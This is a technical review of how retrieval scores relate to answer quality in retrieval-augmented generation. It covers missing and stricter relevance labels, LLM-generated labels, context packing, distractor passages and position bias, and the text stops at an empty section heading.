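A retriever gets no credit for finding a good passage outside the pool, so the reader may answer correctly after what the scores record as a retrieval failure. This happens on LoCoMo, a conversation benchmark. One of its questions asks about a speaker's identity, and the label points to the first session, although sessions 11 to 15 also state that she is a transgender woman. *EverMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system, reports that 12–20% of questions got correct answers even when retrieval had missed every labelled session. Some of those answers may be inferences from related sessions. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko warn that labels are especially likely to be incomplete for questions that require inference. When a memory system rewrites conversations into new entries, the evaluator must also decide how labels on the original turns carry over. *Same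 Ranking, Different Winner* (2026) examines that choice.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, filled in missing labels for 3,657 questions from seven existing test sets. They pooled the top ten results of 25 retrieval systems and discarded passages that three language models all judged irrelevant, which left 116,622 question-passage pairs. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B then debated each pair, one starting from the position that the passage was relevant and the other that it was not. Both had the reference answers, and each criticised the other's arguments for up to two rounds. If they agreed, their verdict became the label. For the 4,056 pairs on which they still disagreed, three crowd workers read the debate and voted.

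The original labels marked 6,976 passages as relevant, and this process added 29,824 more, some of them wrongly. In a test on 700 pairs that experts had also labelled, the debate correctly labelled 98.4% of the relevant passages and 91.9% of the irrelevant ones. Most of the candidates were irrelevant, so if the same error rates hold for the full set, around 7,000 of the new labels are false positives.

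Before the relabelling, unlabelled evidence made up 17.1% of the average system's top ten results. The share ranged from 6.5% for Contriever to 22.3% for BM25 with MuGI, which uses a language model to expand the question before the search. With the new labels, any-evidence recall@10 rose for every system, by 0.17 on average, and 20 of the 25 systems changed rank. For example, the dense retriever ANCE originally scored higher than BM25 with MuGI (0.57 versus 0.51), but scored slightly lower after the relabelling (0.74 versus 0.75).

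NDCG@10 moved the other way for most systems and fell by 0.03 on average. Suppose a question has one labelled passage and a retriever ranks it first, so its NDCG@10 is 1. Relabelling then finds nine more evidence passages, three of which the retriever had already placed at ranks 2 to 4. The retriever has found four times as much evidence as the old labels showed, but its score drops to 0.56 because the ideal ranking now has evidence in all ten places. A fall in NDCG after relabelling therefore doesn't mean that the retriever was overrated.

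Ban and colleagues also checked whether retrieval and answer scores agree better under the new labels. Llama 3.1 8B answered from each system's top ten passages, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Their measure is the share of questions on which retrieval and the answer both succeed or both fail. With $h$ as any-evidence recall@10, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ as the reader's accuracy after retrieval success and failure, it is

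$$\text{agreement}=h\,a_1+(1-h)(1-a_0)$$

Agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.84. With two other small readers it rose from 0.66 to 0.76 and from 0.69 to 0.78.

Part of that gain could come from the higher hit rate alone. If a reader answers 70% of questions correctly regardless of whether retrieval succeeds, raising $h$ from 0.56 to 0.73 lifts agreement from 0.52 to 0.59 by chance. The debating models and the answer judge also worked from the same reference answers, which makes their verdicts more likely to match. The correlation between NDCG@10 and correct answers also rose, from 0.33 to 0.46, which the chance effect can't explain as easily. Missing labels probably account for some of the disagreement between the two scores, but likely less than the 14-point gain suggests. Across the 25 systems, average retrieval and answer scores correlate at 0.985 under the new labels. Ban and colleagues don't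 report this correlation for the old labels, so it doesn't show how much the relabelling helped.

### When label errors change which retriever wins

Label errors don't always matter for choosing a retriever. Suppose retriever A finds evidence for 70 questions out of 100 and retriever B for 75, but some of the evidence has no label:

| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with evidence found | 70 | 75 |
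| Score if 20% of each retriever's finds lack labels | 56 | 60 |
| Score if 10% of A's finds and 20% of B's lack labels | 63 | 60 |

The two retrievers lose 29 hits to missing labels in the second row and 22 in the third, but A ranks ahead only in the third. An error that removes the same proportion of hits from every retriever lowers all the scores without changing their order, while a smaller error can reverse the order if it mainly affects one retriever.

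Missing labels are likely to hurt strong retrievers more, because strong retrievers find passages that the systems behind the original pool missed. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured this with four retrievers of increasing strength on RECOR, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. They had a judge model, phi-4, check whether each five-passage context without labelled evidence supported the reference answer anyway. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the accuracy of a small reader, Qwen3-4B, on these supposed retrieval failures, excluding contexts that phi-4 rated as partly sufficient.

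| Retriever | NDCG@10 | Contexts without labelled evidence | Share of these that contain the answer | Reader's accuracy, $a_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest turn only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.37 |
| BM25, with history | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.45 |
| BM25, with expanded questions | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Hybrid | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | not tested |

As the retriever improves, the reader correctly answers a larger share of the questions for which the labels mark retrieval as failed. This is more likely because more of those "failed" contexts contain the answer than because the reader gets better at answering without evidence. The reader answered 62–67% of questions correctly when phi-4 had found the answer in the context, and 23–30% when it hadn't. With no documents, the reader followed its instructions to abstain and got 1% right.

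Some of the missed evidence was in passages added to RECOR as hard negatives, meaning passages chosen as distractors. One question asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The answer, that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose, appears in a passage marked as negative. The problem also occurs on MTRAG, a benchmark with human labels and no added negatives. There, the share of supposed failures that contained the answer rose from 23% with the weakest retriever to 38–40% with the strongest two. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a sample of RECOR contexts without being told which retriever had produced them, and its labels showed the same trend as phi-4's.

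Labels from a model can also favour systems that use the same model or a related one. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight rerankers to label passages, then scored all eight with each set of labels. Under each set of labels, the reranker that produced them scored highest, followed by others from its family. Yet in 40–50% of comparisons, rerankers matched or beat an established GPT-4o-based judge at reproducing the human assessors' labels or system rankings. Labels can therefore agree well with human judgments on average and still favour some retrievers over others.

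### Passages on the right topic that lack the answer

Labels can also give credit for passages that don't help, such as distractors, because many collections define relevance by topic. Newer schemes are designed to prevent this. The 2025 RAG track at TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations at the US standards agency NIST, gives a grade of 1 to passages that are only related to a question and grades of 2 to 4 to those that answer part of it (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Other schemes derive labels from nuggets or, like eRAG, from the reader's answers.

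*Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) examines what stricter labels change and whether the changes are useful. The study used one model to split each passage into separate claims and another, GPT-4.1, to grade how well the claims support an answer, from 0 (no support) to 3. Passages that already had a positive label kept it only if they scored at least 2. The share of positive labels that remained was 63.4% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, 43.4% on TREC-COVID, which covers research on the pandemic, and only 18.6% on NFCorpus, a medical collection.

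They then rescored the same rankings with the new labels, using 10 or 11 retrieval systems on each of five collections, and compared the old and new leaderboards with Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of systems and counts the pairs $C$ that keep their order and the pairs $D$ that swap. Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

so identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The leaderboard changed on all five collections, and the top system changed on four.

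Removing labels at random can also reorder a leaderboard, especially when many are removed. As a control, Ghosh and colleagues randomly removed as many positive labels from each question and grade as the stricter labeling had, and repeated this 100,000 times. The fourth column below gives the share of random removals that changed the order at least as much as the stricter labels did.

| Collection | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed | Random removals with as much change | Spread in exposure |
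|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.378 | 14 of 45 | 2.4% | 33.9 points |
| SciFact | 0.556 | 10 of 45 | 31.2% | 5.5 points |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 0.636 | 10 of 55 | 47.8% | 5.4 points |
| NFCorpus | 0.733 | 6 of 45 | 11.0% | 7.1 points |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 0.746 | 7 of 55 | 21.1% | 5.3 points |

TREC-COVID was the only collection where the order changed more than random removal would normally produce. With five collections, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would reach 2.4% by luck, but the last column suggests why TREC-COVID might really be different. A system's exposure is the share of its original discounted gain that came from passages the stricter labels reject. On TREC-COVID, this was 47.5% for Contriever and 13.6% for SPLADE-v3, a retriever that learns weights for words. NFCorpus lost far more of its labels, but the losses affected its systems about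 equally. As in the invented example above, the order depended less on the number of errors than on which systems' results they affected.

The stricter labels also contain errors. Two people read 60 passages from a separate set of TREC questions, chosen to include difficult cases. Both found answer evidence in all 16 passages that three judge models had accepted. But of the 14 passages that all three models had rejected, one reader found evidence in 10 and the other in 11. Some of the labels removed from the five collections were therefore probably correct. The procedure also only removes labels, so any evidence that the original assessors missed remains unlabeled.

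### Using the stricter labels to train, choose and predict

Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether these labels lead to better decisions. For training, they fine-tuned a small reranker on three of the collections. One version used the answer-support grades to choose and weight the negative examples, and a control used matched negatives chosen without the grades. With equal weights, using the grades raised NDCG@10 by 0.003 on NFCorpus, 0.002 on TREC-COVID and 0.007 on SciFact. All three confidence intervals include zero, and giving more weight to partly useful passages didn't help reliably either.

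They tested selection on 18 questions and 11 retrieval systems from the TREC 2025 RAG track. In each round they chose the system with the best NDCG@30 on some of the questions, once with the original labels and once with the stricter ones. A reader, Gemma 3 27B, then answered the remaining questions from the chosen system's passages. The answer score was the share of vital nuggets, the essential facts, that the answer fully supported. The reader had either standard instructions to answer from the passages with citations, or longer instructions that also encouraged it to include more distinct facts. Positive numbers favour the stricter labels:

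| Reader's instructions | Answer judge | Change in answer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Qwen3-30B | −0.007 | −0.062 to 0.050 |
| Standard | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.002 | −0.024 to 0.026 |
| Broader coverage | Qwen3-30B | +0.058 | 0.020 to 0.107 |
| Broader coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.032 | 0.007 to 0.059 |

With the standard instructions, using the stricter labels to choose a retriever usually changed the choice but didn't improve the answers. It did improve them when the reader was instructed to cover more facts, possibly because the reader then made more use of the extra evidence, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

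The stricter labels helped to choose a retriever in some cases, but NDCG didn't predict the quality of a system's answers to a new question under either set of labels. The researchers fitted linear models that predict a system's answer score from its NDCG, and tested each model on a question left out of the fitting. All 60 models did worse than guessing the average answer score. The best curved relationship explained less than 1% of the variation.

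In the last test, the researchers removed passages with low answer-support grades from the context, replaced them with better-graded ones from further down the same ranking, and compared the answers with those from contexts with similar random removals. Qwen3-30B, one of two judges, scored the answers from the filtered contexts 0.029 higher, with gains on 13 of 18 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers and found no difference (−0.0003), with eight gains, nine losses and a tie. The two judges agreed on the direction for only eight questions.

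Ghosh and colleagues consider the filter itself sound because human readers found evidence in 14 of 15 passages that only the filter kept, against 11 or 12 of 15 that only the random control kept. Those samples are too small to rule out chance, and they also show that most of the passages the filter removed were useful. The filter may have improved the context too little for both judges to detect it. Even so, a researcher would have reported an improvement with Qwen as the only judge, but not with Claude.

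Ghosh and colleagues use the term "validity-composition problem" for the fact that evidence that a measure works for one purpose doesn't establish that it works for another. People can confirm that a label identifies answer evidence. Showing that the label is also a good training signal, or a good basis for choosing which retriever to buy, requires a separate test with the reader model and instructions that the finished system will use.

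### Labels that ignore how much of the question a passage covers

A passage may contain real evidence but answer only part of a question. Yes-or-no labels give it the same credit as a passage that answers the whole question. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, propose a method called Q-CARE that gives partial credit. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and checks which of them each retrieved passage can answer. The passage's relevance is then

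$$r=\frac{\text{sub-questions the passage can answer}}{\text{all sub-questions}}$$

This number replaces the usual label in precision and NDCG. The TREC 2025 labels are similar, with grade 2 given to a passage that covers one part of the request, 3 for two or three parts and 4 for more.

Choi and colleagues compared 21 retrievers under ordinary and coverage-based precision@10, using 400 questions with a definite answer and 400 open-ended ones. Switching to coverage-based labels changed the rank of 14 retrievers on the definite-answer set and 17 on the open-ended set. Ordinary labels tended to overrate BM25 and retrievers that used expanded questions on the definite-answer set, and to underrate them on the open-ended set. Coverage-based scores also ranked the retrievers more consistently across the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for ordinary scores. This consistency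 doesn't show that the new ranking is right, because a measure that always favoured long passages could also be consistent.

Better evidence comes from a separate test on 320 questions, in which people assessed answers from eight readers. All readers used BM25's top ten passages. The table gives the correlation between each retrieval score and the human assessment of the answer:

| Retrieval score | Definite answer | Open-ended |
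|---|---|---|
| Precision, ordinary labels | 0.286 | 0.264 |
| Precision, coverage-based | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| NDCG, ordinary labels | 0.141 | 0.331 |
| NDCG, coverage-based | 0.372 | 0.431 |

Coverage-based labels do better in every case, but the comparison somewhat favours them. A third of the human score is completeness, the share of sub-questions that the answer addresses, so coverage affects both sides of the correlation. Even the highest correlation, 0.431, leaves more than 80% of the variation in answer scores unexplained.

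The method also scores each passage separately. Suppose a user asks what a new lease costs and when it starts. One retriever returns two passages about the cost, and another returns one about the cost and one about the start date. Every passage answers half the question, so both retrievers get a coverage-based precision of 0.5 and an NDCG of 1, but only the second retriever's context covers the whole question. To tell the retrievers apart, an evaluator has to count the sub-questions that each retriever's passages answer together.

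## What happens to the evidence between the ranked list and the answer

Even with perfect labels, a retrieval score measures only the list that the retriever returns, and later steps also affect whether the answer is correct. Software may cut some of the evidence to fit a length limit. The reader model may answer correctly from its training, or from a passage that was not counted as relevant. Other passages may mislead it, and it may use a passage less effectively when it is in the middle of the prompt than when it is at either end. Researchers have tested each of these effects in controlled experiments.

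### Evidence that never reaches the reader

If the retrieved passages don't fit in the space reserved for them in the prompt, software has to select parts of them, a step called packing. Evaluators normally compute recall before packing, so it doesn't reflect any evidence lost in that step. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measures this loss with a score called answer-in-context, which is 1 if a reference answer appears word for word in the packed text and 0 if it doesn't.

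The main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Several packing methods selected snippets from the retrieved documents, up to 160 tokens, and a small reader, Qwen2.5-3B, answered from them. Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variance in F1. Adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%. On two similar datasets, adding it raised the explained variance by 23 percentage points for MuSiQue and 27 for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

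Recall explains so little partly because it barely varies here. The analysis covers 10,500 cases, since the same questions recur with different packing methods and random seeds, and in 7,739 of them the top five results included all the evidence. Recall is 1 in every one of those cases, so it can't account for any differences among them. Yet 27% of them lost the answer in packing:

| After perfect retrieval | Share of cases | Exact match | F1 |
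|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the context | 73% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Answer missing | 27% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

If the cases where packing lost the answer would otherwise have scored an exact match as often as the rest, packing lowered exact match by about 10 points (0.27 × 0.39). That is probably an overestimate, because in a minority of these cases the context still contained the answer in different words.

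Having the answer in the context is close to a precondition for a right answer, because a reader that copies its answers from the context can't copy a string that isn't there, and exact match checks for that string. But it is far from guaranteeing a right answer. In the table above, the reader missed the exact answer half the time even with all the evidence retrieved and the answer in the context. Bala's reply to the objection that answer-in-context is nearly the same as correctness is partly statistical: the metric correlates with recall at only 0.41, and it separates good answers from bad ones even when recall is perfect. These results show that answer-in-context differs from recall, but they don't address whether it differs from correctness.

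Bala also tested whether changing the packing changed the answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one packer got 5.4 points more of the evidence documents into the context than another, but the context was no more likely to contain the answer (−0.7 points), and F1 didn't improve (−0.8 points, well within chance). The extra evidence mostly linked one fact to the next, and a stronger reader might have made more use of it. On HotpotQA, answer-in-context did change. LLMLingua-2, a compression tool that shortens text by deleting words, reduced it by 24 points and F1 by 12.5 compared with Bala's own packer. This is weaker support, since deleting words damages all of the text and not just the answer.

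All five methods below started from the same retrieved candidates, so any score of the retrieved list is the same for all of them:

| Packing method on HotpotQA | Tokens used | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression with LLMLingua-2 | 130 | 0.233 | 0.326 |
| Most relevant snippets until the space is full | 151 | 0.306 | 0.400 |
| The same, but avoiding repetition | 152 | 0.313 | 0.410 |
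| Heuristic favouring new question words and new documents | 152 | 0.331 | 0.429 |
| Bala's packer | 146 | 0.359 | 0.451 |

Bala's packer repeatedly adds the snippet that brings the most new relevance, question words and sources per token. Its advantage over the heuristic is not reliable. Of 14 comparisons across different datasets, token limits and reader models, 12 showed no clear difference and one favoured the heuristic. On HotpotQA, its advantage over simply filling the available space held for reader models from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

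A 160-token limit allows about one paragraph, whereas ten 512-token chunks would take up more than 5,000 tokens. A system with room for all ten chunks would seldom have to drop the answer. The answer is more likely to be lost when a model condenses the passages first, as happened in *LazyMem*.

### When missing passages make no difference

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 in a RAG system and found almost no change in the answers. Their recall did not measure how much of the evidence was retrieved, so the result does not show that evidence recall is nearly useless as a guide to answer quality.

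Comparing a question's vector with every passage is slow in a large collection, so vector databases usually run an approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search, which checks only some of the passages and may miss a few of the closest. Engineers score such a search by how far it agrees with the exact one:

$$\text{Search recall@}k=\frac{|\tilde N_k\cap N_k|}{k}$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of the $k$ passages closest to the question, and $\tilde N_k$ is the set that the approximate search returns. The score doesn't use relevance labels. With $k = 10$, an exact search scores 1 even if none of its passages contains the answer, and a search that scores 0.4 may have missed six passages that would not have helped answer the question.

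To set the recall level, the researchers took the ten nearest passages for each question and replaced up to six of them with the next nearest, from rank 11 onward. Llama 3.1 8B answered from the resulting ten. They scored its answers by BERTScore, by the similarity of sentence embeddings, and by a language model's grade from 1 to 10. These are the lowest and highest averages across the whole sweep, for the three datasets with human-written reference answers and 200 questions each:

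| Dataset | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.75–0.76 | 0.52–0.55 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.51–0.53 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 0.80 | 0.75–0.76 | 8.66–8.73 |

Some of this flatness probably comes from how the answers are scored. BERTScore pairs each token of the answer with the most similar token of the reference, using embeddings, and averages the similarities. As with token F1, an answer with a wrong date can still score well, because nearly all its tokens match. The average could therefore stay between 0.75 and 0.76 even if a fair number of answers went from right to wrong.

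*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. They scored the same answers in five ways and found correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.85 between the scores. The two similarity scores agreed closely with each other. A third score, from a model that checks whether the reference answer implies the reader's answer, agreed more with exact match and a GPT-4o judge. BERTScore wasn't among the five, but it is also a similarity score.

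BERTScore can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model's grades were just as flat. Those grades averaged around 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for improvement and may mean the grader was lenient. A run with no passages, or with random ones, would show how far each score falls when retrieval fails, but the sweep stops at 0.4. Without that comparison, or any count of the evidence the swaps removed, the experiment shows only that replacing some of the nearest passages with slightly more distant ones did little visible harm.

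The researchers propose scoring approximate search by the distances of the returned passages instead of by recall, and they find that this score follows answer quality much more closely. But the distance score and answer quality both stayed close to their starting values throughout, so a constant score of 1 would probably have followed answer quality about as well.

The reader is still likely to answer some questions correctly when a passage is lost, because another passage may contain the same fact or the reader may have learned it in training. Both raise $a_0$, the reader's accuracy after a retrieval failure.

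Dado and colleagues measured how much retrieval helps by having two readers, Falcon3-10B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer each question with and without the top five passages from Wikipedia. For a question $q$, a context $C$ and an answer-quality score $Q$, the gain is

$$\text{Gain}=\log\frac{Q(\text{answer from }q\text{ and }C)+\epsilon}{Q(\text{answer from }q\text{ alone})+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average gain was positive on all three datasets, but many questions had a gain near zero, and over 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative one. That doesn't mean retrieval turned 30% of the answers from right to wrong. The quality scores are continuous, so a slightly worse wording also counts as a loss.

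They then tried to predict the gain for each question without the reference answer. The ranges below cover both readers, two retrievers, three datasets and three quality scores:

| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Word statistics of the question | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| The retriever's scores for its results | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Question and passages, with a trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
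| The reader's internal state before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both answers, with a trained model | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The retriever's own scores are a poor guide to whether retrieval will improve an answer, which makes sense because they contain no information about what the reader already knows. Predictions improve a lot when they also use information from the reader. The highest correlation, 0.89, is for predicting gains in embedding similarity. For the score that agreed better with exact match and the GPT-4o judge, the best correlation is 0.70. Even so, Dado and colleagues got better answers by using these predictions to decide when to retrieve than by retrieving for every question.

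### Distractors

Ordinary relevance labels treat all passages without evidence alike. A passage about gardening and a passage that seems to answer the question but doesn't both count as zero. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure the difference. They give the reader a question and a single irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer from the passage or else abstain. The distracting effect is the probability that it doesn't abstain:

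$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{abstain}\mid q,p)$$

Measuring a passage's distracting effect takes little computation, since the reader doesn't have to write an answer. The researchers call a passage a weak distractor if its effect is below 0.2 and a hard one if it is above 0.8. A reader may also fail to abstain because it doesn't follow the instructions and answers from its own knowledge, so the researchers use the effect mainly to compare passages for the same question.

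One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). A distractor written by a language model describes a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage has a distracting effect of 1.00 for the small reader Falcon3-3B, which named the wrong film even when the prompt also contained the passage with the right one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the effect is only 0.04. Readers tend to agree on which passages are more distracting, but they can differ widely in how easily they are misled.

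Adding one hard distractor to the evidence passage lowered the accuracy of seven reader models by 5.9 to 11.5 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Adding a weak distractor lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The hard distractor affected the 70-billion-parameter model least, but that model's accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

Trappolini and colleagues ran a test that shows what this means for retrieval metrics. On the same dataset, they gave each reader one relevant passage together with either four weak distractors or four hard ones:

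| Reader | Accuracy with four weak distractors | Accuracy with four hard distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.1 |

Recall is 1 and precision is 0.2 in both conditions, and the rank-based measures don't differ either, so no standard metric could have predicted these gaps. This is one reason the paper proposes an alternative metric, UDCG, which lowers a context's score for the distractors it contains.

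The contexts are extreme, because the top five results of a real retriever rarely contain one relevant passage and four hard distractors. But Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor in the top ten results of dense retrievers for over 60% of questions, and stronger retrievers tended to return harder ones.

Distractors can do even more harm when the evidence is missing, because a reader that might have answered from its own knowledge may take a wrong answer from the context instead. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on contexts full of hard distractors, half of them without any relevant passage. Its accuracy on test questions with no relevant passage in the prompt ($a_0$) rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, while its accuracy on those with one rose only from 56.7% to 59.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 40.3%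 to 49.4% with no change in retrieval, mostly because $a_0$ improved. Training on ordinary retrieved passages raised overall accuracy to about 47%, but it helped more on questions with evidence and less on those without. The test deliberately included many hard contexts, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

Most of these readers date from 2024. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones in *MUDDLE*, using whole documents as distractors. Each of their 270 questions has its answer in one long PDF. They added two or four other documents, either on a similar topic or drawn at random from the distractors of other questions. The random documents were about as long as the similar ones, so the comparison separates the effect of topic from the effect of extra text.

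| Reader | Source alone | 2 random | 2 similar | 4 random | 4 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.707 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.726 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.707 | 0.682 |

For gpt-5-mini, similar documents lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones, a difference that is statistically significant when the two context sizes are combined. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, and with four documents it was slightly higher with similar ones than with random ones. Grok's accuracy fell by 6 points with four similar documents, but it fell by more than half as much with random ones.

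These effects are smaller than the earlier ones, though it isn't clear that better readers are the reason. Luo and colleagues chose their distractors by topic, while Amiraz and colleagues chose passages that the reader was likely to answer from. A fair comparison would need hard distractors selected for each new reader. Current readers seem able to ignore a good deal of unrelated text, but some still lose accuracy when given text that resembles the evidence.

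### Position in the prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved the document containing the answer to different places in a long context. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest in between, a U-shaped curve that they named "lost in the middle". *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists MPT-30B, LongChat-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, all now old, among the models with this pattern. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it using 20 documents and Vicuna-7B, another model from 2023. Accuracy was 62.8% with the answer document first, 53.3%, 52.2% and 51.3% with it fifth, tenth and fifteenth, and 63.5% with it last.

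The architecture may be partly responsible. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens have more chances to influence what follows. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shaped pattern of influence mathematically and finds it in untrained networks. Standard training didn't remove it from the networks compared.

Fine-tuning can add a bias of its own, and here distractors come back in. Ma and colleagues consider an ideal reader that has learned everything its training contexts can teach about where answers are. Let $r_j$ be the probability it assigns to the passage $x_j$, in place $j$, being the one with the answer. If the distractors in a context are independent of one another, then

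$$\log r_j=\log\pi(j)+\log\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)}+c$$

where $\pi(j)$ is how often the answer was in place $j$ during training, $F_1$ is how likely such a passage is as an answer passage, $F_{0,j}$ is how likely it is as a distractor in that place, and $c$ is the same for every place. Retrievers tend to put the most answer-like distractors first. An answer-like passage near the top is therefore weaker evidence, and the reader learns to discount it.

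Their experiments fit this account. After fine-tuning on contexts in retrieval order, Vicuna-7B scored 53.3% with the answer document first and 67.5% with it last. After fine-tuning on shuffled contexts, it scored 62.2% and 65.3%. With the answer document in the middle, both fine-tuned models scored about 65%, compared with 52% for the original model.

NDCG's steady rank discount doesn't match the U-curve, but with five passages in the context, this mismatch matters less than the distractors do. The accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 7B in the table below come from Cuconasu and colleagues, who changed the position of one relevant passage among weak distractors, then repeated the test with a hard distractor in a fixed position. The NDCG row is calculated from the formula.

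| Place of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy, weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy, hard distractor in place 3 | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, hard distractor in place 5 | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Moving the evidence from first place to last lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.39 but raises accuracy by 2 points. Putting a hard distractor in last place leaves NDCG unchanged but lowers accuracy by 7 to 8 points. The distractor also lowers accuracy more in last place than in the middle, so this reader is easier to mislead in the positions where it uses evidence best.

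Cuconasu and colleagues' main result is that a passage's position hardly matters in realistic contexts. They arranged the top five passages from a dense retriever with a reranker in several ways. One arrangement put the highest-ranked passages where the reader had used evidence best in controlled tests, and another put them where distractors had done the least harm.

| Reader | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random | Best places for evidence | Safest places for distractors |
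|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from random order. Evidence and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an arrangement that gives the top results a favourable place helps both. The retriever's order came last or tied for last with all four readers, and for Qwen it was 2.5 points behind random order. Reversing the list, which puts the top-ranked result next to the question, takes almost no computation and did at least as well every time. It would also lower NDCG in most cases if NDCG were computed on the order in the prompt. The retriever's ranking still matters a great deal for which passages make the top five. Experiments that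 rerank a longer list before cutting it test that separate effect.

Five passages is a short context, and position could matter more in longer ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with newer readers, using 500 questions per language and five positions for the answer document. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. In Ma and colleagues' test, the gap was 12 points for Vicuna-7B. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so with 500 questions a gap of 2 points may be mostly noise.

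The bias persists in some settings. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points, though GPT-5.2 had only 1.2. Li and colleagues also report that models which reason at length before answering show almost no bias, though this takes more compute. *Lost at the End* (2026) describes a bias towards the start of the context, instead of a U-curve, when models answer questions about images using retrieved passages. It also cites earlier work in which the direction of the bias varied by model family. A fixed discount by rank therefore can't fit all reader models. For a large recent model that answers in English from 20 documents or fewer, weighting all positions equally is probably close enough.

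## How the choice of retriever changes the relation

Recall measures whether the evidence is in the results, but the retriever also determines which wrong passages come with it. Two retrievers with equal recall can therefore lead the same reader to different answers. In a test by Trappolini and colleagues, harder distractors alone lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy by about nine points.

A retriever would need much higher recall to make up for a loss like that. Suppose a retriever finds the evidence for 80% of questions, and the reader answers 87.8% of questions correctly when the evidence is found and 30% when it isn't. If a second retriever's wrong passages lower the 87.8% to 78.7%, that retriever has to find the evidence for 95% of questions to match the first. The loss is usually smaller, since that test was an extreme case.

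### Why a stronger retriever's misses do more harm

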